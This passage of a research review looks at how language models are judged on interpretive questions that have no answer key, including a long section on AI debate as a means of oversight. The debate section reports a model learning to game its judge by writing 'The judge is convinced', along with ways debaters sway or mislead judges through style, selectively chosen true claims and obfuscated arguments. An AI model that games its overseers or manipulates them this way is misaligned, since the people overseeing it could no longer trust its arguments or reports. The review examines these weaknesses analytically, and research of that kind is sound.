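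De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call the trained model "decisive but pliable" because it commits to a verdict more readily and keeps to it when the options are swapped, but reaches that verdict within whatever account of the situation the user supplies. They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to use the most readily available premise, which is the one in the user's question. They have not tested this explanation directly, but a second result fits it. Putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt reduced its changes of verdict to 2.1%, while its acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%.

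The evidence that judgement got worse is weaker than the evidence that consistency improved. Scores on the fables fell by only 3.1 points, and the test accepts only one moral for each fable, which has the same problems as any other reference answer. The study also trained only one small model. But it shows that consistency improved greatly without any improvement in judgement.

The study's contrast between consistency and validity is also less clear than its title suggests. To test whether the model sides with the storyteller, the researchers present a conflict from each person's point of view and check whether the model tells both that they are right. They count this as a measure of validity, but it is another consistency test, and it revealed a problem that changing the order of the options did not. A tester could do something similar with James's novella by asking the same question once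 as a follower of Wilson and once as a believer in the ghosts. A model that agreed with both would fail, even if the order of the options never affected its answers.

### Three models and three students

Comparing models avoids some of these problems, because a mistake that only one model makes will show up as a disagreement. But models can also agree because they have learned the same mistake.

*Language Models reach higher Agreement than Humans in Historical Interpretation* (Celli and Spathoulas, 2025) reports agreement (kappa) for three versions of a task in which models and students labelled decades with the phases of a theoretical cycle. The models' much higher agreement in the five-phase version was only one of the results.

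| Task | Models | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Five phases | 0.330 | 0.091 |
| Three phases | 0.228 | 0.253 |
| Five phases, with a suggested sequence | 0.274 | 0.258 |

The students agreed slightly more than the models when there were three phases, so the title is true of only some versions of the task.

In the last version, Celli and Spathoulas told everyone to assume a standard sequence of phases and then decide whether to change any labels. The students' kappa nearly tripled, although they had learned nothing more about the history. People who start from the same default and change little of it will agree, whether or not the default is right. Models that have learned the same standard account of a period could agree for the same reason.

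Celli and Spathoulas attribute the students' disagreements to personal views, such as political opinions, and the models' disagreements to skipped phases. In the five-phase task, the models skipped a phase seven times and the students three times. But the students broke the rule against labelling too many decades in a row as crises 11 times, and the models broke it three times. The students also said in an interview that Roman history was difficult because the descriptions contained a lot about wars and little about the economy. So unclear instructions and missing information may explain much of the students' disagreements. In the abstract, Celli and Spathoulas also attribute the models' disagreements to hallucinations, or invented information, but in the conclusion they report none in this experiment.

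Although agreement among the three students was low, they all also gave the answer about China in the 1960s that Celli and Spathoulas count as Eurocentric. By that standard, the students shared a bias.

Models sometimes agree with each other less than people do. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) compared how models and people coded descriptions of synchronised behaviour, such as singing or dancing together. The average kappa was 0.233 between models and 0.573 between people. For synchronised singing, which people found easy to identify, it was 0.271 between models and 0.920 between people.

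### Which sentences matter?

Choosing the sentences that matter in a text is an early step in interpreting it, and there is no agreed correct choice. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences chosen by 18 models with passages that people had highlighted for their own purposes in 120 web documents. Each model ranked every sentence by importance, and the researchers took the top fifth as its choices.

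In a document of 70 sentences, each reader or model would contribute 14. Two readers shared about 4.1 of these, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, shared 8.7. Some overlap is inevitable because both people and models favour sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths. After the researchers subtracted this expected overlap, two readers shared 0.6 sentences and the two models shared 2.8.

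Those two models agreed unusually closely. The median pair of models agreed a little over twice as much as two readers, and the smallest models agreed with each other about as much as readers did. The comparison also favoured the models, because the researchers took each model's top choices but had to pick at random from the passages of readers who had highlighted too many. When they picked the models' sentences similarly at random, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 still agreed about three times as much as two readers.

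A more basic difference is that the models were told to look for important sentences, while the readers had no instructions. Some of the models' extra agreement may therefore come from all the models doing the same task. The comparison doesn't show that the readers found the important sentences and the models missed them.

The results from newer models are still a reason for caution. Models from 2026 agreed with readers nearly three times as much as models from 2024 did, and almost as much as readers agree with each other. Agreement between models started higher and grew by a similar factor, reaching more than four times the agreement between readers. If models continue to improve in this way, they will agree with each other more and more, mostly on choices that readers do not share.

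### Judges that agree with each other

The same pattern appears when models mark answers. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), three people and five models scored each of 1,182 answers on three criteria. The answers were to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two people, between two models, and between a model and a person.

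| Criterion | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On task quality, which depends on requirements that a judge can verify, the models agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with one another. On the other two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues treat as subjective, the models agreed with each other as much as people did, but agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much. Someone who measured only the agreement between models would have missed this difference.

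The study used everyday questions about health and money, which differ greatly from literary criticism. The models may also have had trouble with some of the languages, since the gap between the two kinds of agreement was large in Bengali and almost absent in Telugu. But the study shows that agreement between judges can be equally high whether or not they share people's standards.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) found a larger gap when two people and five models judged whether later research had answered 90 astronomy questions. The leading models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.60, while the two people agreed at only 0.17, so reporting the models' agreement as the reliability of the judgements would have overstated it more than threefold. However, each model agreed with the professional annotator at least as well as the other person did. Mao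 reasonably blames the categories, which even careful people could not apply in the same way, rather than the models.

### How many judges are ten judges?

Researchers often average the marks of several model judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. This works well only if the errors are mostly independent. Suppose that n judges make errors of the same average size, with variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the error in their average is

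σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were independent, the average of m judges would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges, which is the number of independent judges that would do equally well:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, judges with unrelated errors. A hundred are equivalent to only about 1.7. Adding more cannot raise the figure above 1/0.6, which is also about 1.7, so two judges with unrelated errors would be better than any number of these.

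Ten models could easily make related errors about *The Turn of the Screw*, because they were probably all trained on much the same criticism. If they all mark down an essay for treating the ghosts as real, the researcher may have found one opinion repeated ten times. The formula also leaves out any error that every judge makes on every essay, such as giving two marks too many. Averaging cannot reduce that kind of error.

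Mukherjee and colleagues' results show how quickly the benefit of extra judges declines. They averaged two people's scores and measured how closely the models, and then the third person, matched that average. They report the results as angles, which correspond to roughly these correlations:

| Criterion | One model | Two models | Five models | The third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
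| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Two models were enough to match the third person on task quality, but five were not enough on the other criteria. The formula predicts the gains from adding models fairly well if r is the correlation between the models' scores. For hallucinations, r is about 0.35, so five models count as about 2.1 independent ones. The correlation of 0.29 for one model should therefore rise to 0.29 × √2.1, or 0.42, for five, and the observed figure is 0.41.

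Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would fall short of the third person on both subjective criteria. This is probably too pessimistic, because they assume that the benefit of each extra model shrinks by a nearly constant factor, whereas under the formula it shrinks more slowly. The formula gives a limit of about 0.49 for hallucinations, above the third person's 0.44, and about 0.42 for acceptable language, just below the third person's 0.43. Still, a researcher would need a large panel of models to match one extra person.

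Choosing models from different companies may not help much. In another part of the study, the two judges in each of the three pairs with the most similar scores came from different companies. Nakayashiki and Watanabe also found that models that differed in maker, country, size and kind of release agreed with each other more than twice as much as readers did.

On a contested question, nobody can measure r, the correlation between the judges' errors, because that would require knowing the correct marks. But researchers can plant false quotations in essays and see which ones each judge misses. If the judges miss the same ones, that is a good reason to distrust their agreement. Judges that miss different ones may still share a mistaken view of the ghosts.

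### When agreement is informative

Agreement between models can be useful for finding evidence. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) tested twelve models on finding borrowings from earlier texts in classical Chinese histories, and experts decided which of the proposed borrowings were valid. The experts accepted 88.5% of those that at least two models had proposed and 65.1% of those that only one had proposed. A historian with limited time could sensibly check the first group before the second, but should not discard the second, since nearly two thirds of its proposals were valid and some may be borrowings that the other models overlooked.

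The experts in that study agreed fairly well on whether an accepted borrowing was a quotation or a paraphrase, with a kappa of 0.71. They agreed much less on its function in the text (0.32) and the attitude it expressed (0.27). So although agreement among the models worked for finding borrowings, that is no reason to rely on it for deciding what a borrowing means.

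## How should a score treat disagreement that is legitimate?

When experts disagree about what a passage means, researchers usually score a model against the majority's answer or the average of the experts' judgements. Both methods make sense if there is one right answer and the experts sometimes miss it. But if the experts hold different views that are each defensible, both methods lose information about those views.

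### What a vote or an average discards

Suppose ten critics all call one passage ironic, but only six of them call a second passage ironic and the other four call it sincere. A majority vote labels both passages ironic. A model that calls the second passage sincere gets no credit, though four of the ten critics agree with it.

An average can describe an opinion that nobody holds, as with the four critics who marked an essay 5, 5, 2 and 2. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict how people disagree about texts. In one of its datasets, four people rated how close two questions were in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", they gave −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average, 1.25, looks like mild agreement that the questions are similar.

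Researchers can avoid both problems by recording the share of experts who chose each answer, known as a soft label. The soft label for the disputed passage would be 60% ironic and 40% sincere. But shares also lose information, as Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli show in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026). They studied the labels three research assistants gave to 1,677 short units of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, using up to three of eight emotions per unit.

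Suppose four readers do the same task. For one sentence, two choose only sadness and two choose only trust. For another, two choose both emotions and two find none. Sadness and trust each have a 50% share for both sentences, but the readers disagree about which emotion the first sentence expresses and about whether the second expresses any.

One of the three assistants also named an emotion for only 184 units, while the other two did so for 1,593 and 1,369. The form had a separate option for "no emotion", so a blank was not a judgement. Counting the blanks as "no emotion" would have added many disagreements about Hemingway that the assistants had not expressed.

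### Keeping the judgements apart

It is safest to record each expert's own judgement and reasons. Researchers can later calculate a majority, an average or the share holding each view, but they cannot recover the individual judgements from those summaries. Individual records also expose errors that cancel out in the total. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' results still predicts the overall share of 50% perfectly. Scored only on overall shares, a model could likewise get full marks while wrongly predicting that Freudian critics of *The Turn of the Screw* accept the ghosts as real and their opponents do not.

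Written answers have no labels to count, but testers can give the judge several reference readings. Hershcovich and colleagues suggest that scholars write more than one response to a question, to show different ways of answering it, and that judges stay open to other responses. In the LALA benchmark, a second ideal answer that included some foreboding in its reading of Othello's speech would have kept a model from being penalized for a similar reading.

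When readings exclude one another, each expert can divide a probability of 100% among them. Hershcovich and colleagues want the record to distinguish one expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts. For example, ten critics might each give a 60% probability that James's governess imagines the ghosts, or six might be certain that she does and four certain that she does not. The average is 60% in both cases, but the critics are unsure only in the first. When readings can both be right, as with the two readings of Karen Blixen's old woman, experts should rate each one separately.

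### Scoring a distribution

Suppose experts split 60 to 40 between two readings. The Brier loss is a common way to score a model's probabilities against their choices. For each expert, the researcher counts the chosen reading as 1 and the other as 0, then adds up the squared differences between these numbers and the model's probabilities. The expected loss is the average of these sums over all the experts, and lower is better.

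If a model puts all its weight on the majority reading, its loss is 0 against the majority and 1² + 1² = 2 against the minority:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.80

If it reports 60 to 40, its loss is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 against the majority and 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 against the minority:

0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48

Both models name the same favourite, so a key based on the majority vote would give them the same mark.

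More generally, if the model gives the majority reading a probability of p,

expected loss = 0.48 + 2(p − 0.6)²

The model therefore scores best by reporting its actual estimate of the split. The 0.48 comes entirely from the experts' disagreement, so no model can score below it. For a split of 90 to 10, the minimum is only 0.18. Researchers should subtract the minimum before they compare questions, or every model will look worse on the contested ones.

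The formula also barely penalizes a model that has no information about the critics. If that model answers 50 to 50, its expected loss is 0.50, only 0.02 more than the best possible. A small panel could not separate it from the best possible model on one question. If six of ten critics prefer a reading, the share in the whole profession could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

### Three judgements about one answer

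A distribution of expert opinion shows how many experts favour a reading, but an unpopular reading may have an excellent defence. In September 2026, Hershcovich and colleagues proposed judging a response's errors, support and plausibility separately, which distinguishes a reading's popularity from the quality of its defence. Crediting a statement to the wrong person counts as an error. The mark for support covers relevant context and how the response treats the alternatives.

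Take a short answer arguing that the governess imagines the ghosts because Mrs. Grose, the housekeeper, never sees them. It does not mention that Mrs. Grose recognises Peter Quint from the governess's description. Four critics might mark it like this:

| Critic | Errors | Evidence and context, out of 5 | Probability that the reading is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2 | 85% |
| 2 | None | 2 | 70% |
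| 3 | None | 3 | 20% |
| 4 | None | 2 | 10% |

The critics disagree sharply about the ghosts but agree that the answer is accurate and rather poorly defended. If each had given only one overall mark, a reader could not tell whether a low mark from critic 4 was for the argument or the conclusion.

Hershcovich and colleagues would also record the passages cited, the assumptions about context, and what might change the account, so that experts can find where they disagree. Critics may still let how plausible they find a reading influence their marks for its evidence. Researchers could check whether critics who find a reading more plausible also give the same answer higher marks for evidence, which they do not in the table.

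### 277 philosophers and their imitations

Researchers may want language models to play the experts because keeping every expert's judgement is expensive, but the models' answers can vary less than the experts' do. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the university, doctorate and specialisms of each of 277 philosophers, and had each model answer 100 survey questions as each philosopher. On a scale from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", the real philosophers' answers to a question had an average variance of 0.062. The models' averages ranged from 0.026 to 0.043, so the philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as large. On the project's web page, Shi and Haupt select the answer options differently and report ratios of 1.8 to 3.6.

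The models' answers were also correlated too strongly across philosophical questions. Shi and Haupt looked for underlying dimensions to account for the differences between philosophers. The first six accounted for 22.4% of the variation among the real philosophers and between 28% and 34% among the simulated ones. A few of a simulated philosopher's opinions would therefore predict the rest better than a real philosopher's would.

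The models' answers matched some real differences between specialists and other philosophers but exaggerated others. In a full survey of 1,785 philosophers, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted theism, a far higher share than among other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced this. Specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, but in the models' answers the gap averaged 69 points.

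The experiment may underestimate what the models know about philosophical disagreement. Shi and Haupt set the temperature to 0, so each model gave its single most probable answer. If a model knew that 55% of one group and 45% of another accept a view, it could answer "accept" for everybody in the first group and "reject" for everybody in the second. Its answers would then show no disagreement within either group and exaggerate the difference between them, as a majority vote does. The human figures are also rough, because the philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions on average. If they had chosen their questions at random, only about ten philosophers would have answered both questions in any given pair.

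Asking a model directly how people's answers split is a better test of what it knows. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared this with asking a model for the most likely answer ten times and counting the results. On the texts that divided people most, asking directly came closer to how people actually split in 98% of comparisons. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that the latest models still understate how much opinions vary.

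A simulated panel can match the human shares on every question and still be unbelievable. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, wrote a simple program that drew each answer to a survey of values independently from the human shares. It matched those shares on every question, but many of its simulated people held combinations of opinions unlike those of any real respondent. Suppose half of a group of critics think the ghosts are real and the governess protects the children from them, while the other half think she imagines the ghosts and harms the children. The program would make about a quarter of its critics say that she protects the children from ghosts she has imagined. In the main tests, all six language models matched the real respondents less well than this program did.

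### Vagueness and excuses

A critic of pluralist scoring could object that it rewards answers like "Critics have long disagreed about the ghosts, and the novella supports several readings," which is true but almost uninformative, since a model can satisfy everybody by listing opinions without committing to any. The Brier example gives the objection some force, because the penalty for a 50 to 50 answer was only 0.02. The critic could add that if researchers treat disagreement as legitimate, a model or a careless expert can pass off any mistake as a perspective.

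Testers can respect disagreement about readings and still mark accuracy and support strictly. The vague sentence contains no errors, but it gives no evidence for any reading, so it should get the lowest mark on the second of the three judgements. An answer that says Miles survives the novella fails the first judgement, however many people agree with it. Wu and Bodhwani similarly require evidence that people hold or can defend the views a model presents, since a model could otherwise gain credit for variety by inventing positions.

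A model can cover several views without being bland. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which covering more viewpoints was associated with somewhat less political neutrality.

Researchers can also separate experts' mistakes from their views. In one dataset from the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe, four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, and explained every label. All four then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid. If a person later rejects their own explanation, the label was probably a mistake. If people who chose a different label accept the explanation, the disagreement is probably legitimate. Critics could do the same with readings of a novel, though they would need much longer.

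The reply works better for accuracy than for support, because experts can also disagree about what supports a conclusion, as Goldhagen and Browning do about the policemen's excuses. A strict common mark for support is fair only where the experts share a standard. Where they don't, the researcher has to keep each expert's mark for support separate too.

Strict marking also doesn't settle how to score a model that defends both readings of James well and chooses neither. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between covering the range of views, following a view the user specifies, and matching the share of a population that holds each view. A tester can ask for any of these, or for the model's own verdict, but should tell the model which.

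### Predicting critics and reading books

Matching the spread of expert opinion is a different skill from producing a good reading. In the competition, the three best systems first predicted how each individual would label a text, then calculated the share of people choosing each label. The winning system benefited most from examples of the same person's earlier labels, while facts such as age and gender added little. Such a system succeeds largely by modelling the readers. Even so, when predicting whether a particular person would find an online reply ironic, it was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common label.

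Training a model to find correct answers may not help it predict disagreement. Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models built on the same base but trained on problems with checkable answers. The models predicted how people's answers would divide on texts involving hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. On a random sample, which included many texts that people agreed about, the reasoning models predicted the split more accurately than the chat models in 62% of comparisons, but on the texts that divided people most, they did so in only 18%. Step-by-step reasoning improved the chat models' predictions, so the training on problems with one right answer is a more likely cause of the poor results than the reasoning itself. All of these models are now old.

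A model can also write a good reading that hardly any expert yet accepts. In 1933, few critics thought that James's governess imagined the ghosts. On a test of how well models predict critics' opinions, a model would have scored well by giving that reading very little weight, and badly if it was convinced by the argument Edmund Wilson published a year later.

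## Does debate help a judge when no answer is known to be right?

Edmund Wilson persuaded some critics to read *The Turn of the Screw* differently, and he could do so only because they were willing to change their minds. But a judge who is open to good arguments may also give in to bad ones. Some researchers hope to reduce this risk with debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model decides which is right. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. In many experiments, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

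Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. The main difference is that an ordinary chatbot chooses which answer to defend.

### Why the truth is expected to win

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models by having them debate each other, with a human judge picking the winner. They expected this to favour the truth, reasoning roughly that an argument for a false conclusion must contain a mistake, and the opponent can win by finding it. The judge would then have to examine only the disputed step. If that step were still too hard, the debaters would break it into smaller ones until they reached something the judge could check. A debater who expected this would do better by defending the true answer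 from the start.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that a function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to one call to a software library, and then to whether the installed version matches the library's documentation. The judge can look up the version without reading the rest of the code.

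A debate about James's ghosts could start in the same way. If the debaters dispute whether Mrs. Grose mentioned another man before the governess described Quint, the judge can check the passage. But the judge cannot look up the answer to their next disagreement, which will be about whether such a hint could explain why the governess described his red hair and borrowed clothes.

The reasoning therefore assumes that one side is wrong and that the narrowing ends in something the judge can check. If James meant to leave the matter open, the judge has no correct side to pick. Zhang and his co-authors make a similar assumption explicit by excluding statements with no definite truth value from their mathematical guarantees for questioning a single model.

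### Early experiments, 2018 to 2024

Irving and his co-authors tested debate with a program that recognised a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. When two competing agents chose the pixels to reveal, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Later researchers mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories and other long texts. Two studies from 2022 found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reached the opposite conclusion using people as debaters. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the 2023 researchers attributed their result to longer debates, the judges' freedom to ask questions, and the judges having no access to the story.

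Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that the debaters had partly been helping them by finding evidence. A critic who judges a reading of James with the novella open might therefore gain less from debate than a historian with no time to read hundreds of interrogations. In both cases, though, it is uncertain how far the results apply, because the experimenters measured success against a hidden answer key and interpretive disputes have no such key.

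### Disputed claims with a known answer

Recent experiments have used questions that people disagree about, but nearly all still score judges against an answer key. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose 121 claims about COVID-19 and recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, either argued both sides over three rounds or acted as a lone consultant. A judgement counted as correct if it matched the label that experts had given the claim after checking it against scientific articles.

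In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) held debates about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three short turns each, and judges succeeded if they chose the statement that the researchers had written as the true one.

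| Questions | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate did better than consultancy in both experiments, but two problems weaken the second result. The judges who saw debates started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. The percentages also imply that there were only about 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy, which is too few to be confident that the difference between their final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, isn't due to chance.

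The comparison also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. In the COVID-19 experiment, the published breakdown implies that judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer and 37% of the time when it defended the wrong one. If judges had trusted it to the same degree, a consultant that was right about 70% of the time would have matched debate:

0.70 × 84% + 0.30 × 37% ≈ 70%

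So debate is most useful when a lone adviser is unreliable. On a contested question, nobody can calculate how reliable the adviser is.

Debate helped language models less consistently as judges. In experiments by Carro and her colleagues in 2026, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, though that drop could be due to chance.

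Elasky and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion and treat it as evidence. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique.

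Further rounds of debate may matter more in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a weakened judge that read an extra rebuttal was nearly as accurate as a normal judge that didn't. A model that argued without an opponent learned tricks such as writing "The judge is convinced".

### Detective stories

A detective story is closer to literary interpretation because the same clues can support different accounts of what happened. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) had models debate who was guilty in four such stories. One model accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often believed guilty. Both knew all the evidence and had to keep to the facts. Each of 369 people then read one debate about a story they had not read and tried to name the real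 culprit.

The researchers rewrote one side's speeches in most of the debates to make them longer, add jargon, include fallacies or repeat early information. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. They had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six model judges and moved none the other way, so an ordinary change of style might have less effect. The 30% of people who could tell which side had been rewritten chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%).

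Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But they kept the same order throughout each story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder. Together the figures imply that judges were right about half the time, no better than guessing, even though both debaters knew all the evidence and had been told to be accurate.

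Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Focusing on physical evidence may have helped them, or these stories may just have depended on physical clues. Researchers could find out by telling a random half of the judges to focus on physical evidence.

### When there is no key at all

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, took the unusual step of using questions without correct answers. Four models, all now old, debated 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, and another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. The researchers could not calculate the judge's accuracy, so they measured how often each debater won.

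The judge usually chose the same side of a question whoever was defending it. In debates where the models took turns to speak, 85.9% of its verdicts on a typical question favoured the same side, compared with 77.7% in consultancies. Carro and her co-authors suspect that the judge's earlier opinions largely decided the outcome, though some positions are also easier to defend than others. The debater who spoke second also had an advantage.

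Models won more often when they defended the position they had chosen before the debate. The study takes this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the debaters and the judge had probably learned similar moral opinions from similar training data, so a model defending its own opinion may often have been defending the judge's as well. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that models had written against their own opinions as clearer and more relevant. The win rate on a contested question therefore measures how well a model persuades a particular judge, and it can give the opposite result from a direct comparison of the arguments.

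### Judges who already have a view

People tend to favour information that fits what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In scalable oversight, that belief may be that the model is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people and questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, and the model's answer was correct on exactly three. People were right 55% of the time by themselves and 71% after talking to the model, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

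Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. They typically multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about three, compared with about five for those who had not read the arguments. Reading the arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not clearly improve accuracy overall. In a second study, people researched a model's long answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were incorrect.

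Debate can also strengthen a belief the judge already holds. In one of their 2026 experiments, Carro and her colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from either a true or a false belief about the topic. After the debates, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for those with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for those with the false one. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro started from the false belief, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

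A Freudian critic and a reader who believes the ghosts in Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* are real could read the same debate about the story and each become more certain of their own view. Without an answer key, an experimenter could tell that the two had moved further apart, but not which of them had been misled.

### An honest debater can still steer

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even if both debaters tell the truth and the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their example, the judge must decide whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. Nobody asked the judge to decide the cause, and an opponent who cares only about winning has little reason to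 contest it.

They support the argument with a mathematical model in which a debater reports a probability in each round and the opponent can challenge any report that is too far out. The debater shifts every report slightly, up or down depending on some hidden fact. If the shift, Δ, is small enough, it hardly affects the verdict. But over T rounds, the information that the reports reveal about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to

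Δ² × T

until there is nothing more to reveal. By this measure, a shift one tenth the size needs a hundred times as many rounds to reveal as much.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge the average shift over many recent rounds. Random errors mostly cancel in an average, so checking 100 rounds together can reveal a steady shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round, but the judge has to do more checking.

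The mathematics measures how much the transcript reveals, not whether it misleads anyone, so the bridge example illustrates the danger but doesn't prove it. The danger is still easy to imagine in literature, where a debater could use only genuine quotations to argue that Mrs. Grose never sees the ghosts, but choose them all to make the governess sound hysterical. The proposed remedy would not help here because it compares each report with an accurate one, and critics have no agreed neutral selection of quotations to use as the standard.

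### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate depends on whether the opponent can find the mistake in an argument. An obfuscated argument contains a mistake that neither debater can locate. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, when they had people debate counterintuitive physics questions.

A quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime even when nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater might claim that such a number is prime because it has no factor below some large number X, other than 1, and none from X upwards, other than itself. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without knowing something about the factors.

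Checking a sample of the steps does not help much. Suppose a long argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check ten at random. The judge will miss the false step 90% of the time. If the judge thought beforehand that the argument was equally likely to be sound or to contain one such flaw, ten successful checks would raise the probability that it is sound only to

1 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%

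Obfuscated arguments may be a worse problem in philosophy. The physics questions had accepted answers, so the honest debater at least knew that something was wrong. A philosopher who finds a conclusion unbelievable but cannot fault any step may be facing either an obfuscated argument or a good argument for a surprising truth. Anselm of Canterbury argued in the eleventh century that God must exist because a being that exists is greater than one that is only imagined. Bertrand Russell remarked that it is easier to feel sure this kind of argument is fallacious than to find exactly where the fallacy lies, and its critics still disagree about where it is. Words such as "necessary" can also change meaning between steps, so that each step looks true when the judge reads it on its own.

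Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which one model can defeat another's unsound argument without finding the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither model can locate the flaw, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the claims, and the unsound argument loses because the prover cannot show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

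Some sound arguments also lose, because the method accepts only stable ones, meaning those whose conclusions change little when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. Suppose a philosopher's conclusion needs ten independent premises. If each has a probability of 95%, all ten are true with a probability of about 60%. At 90% each, the figure falls to 35%. Many philosophical arguments are probably this unstable. A historian's argument from ten independent witnesses to the same event is more stable, because doubts about one witness change the conclusion little.

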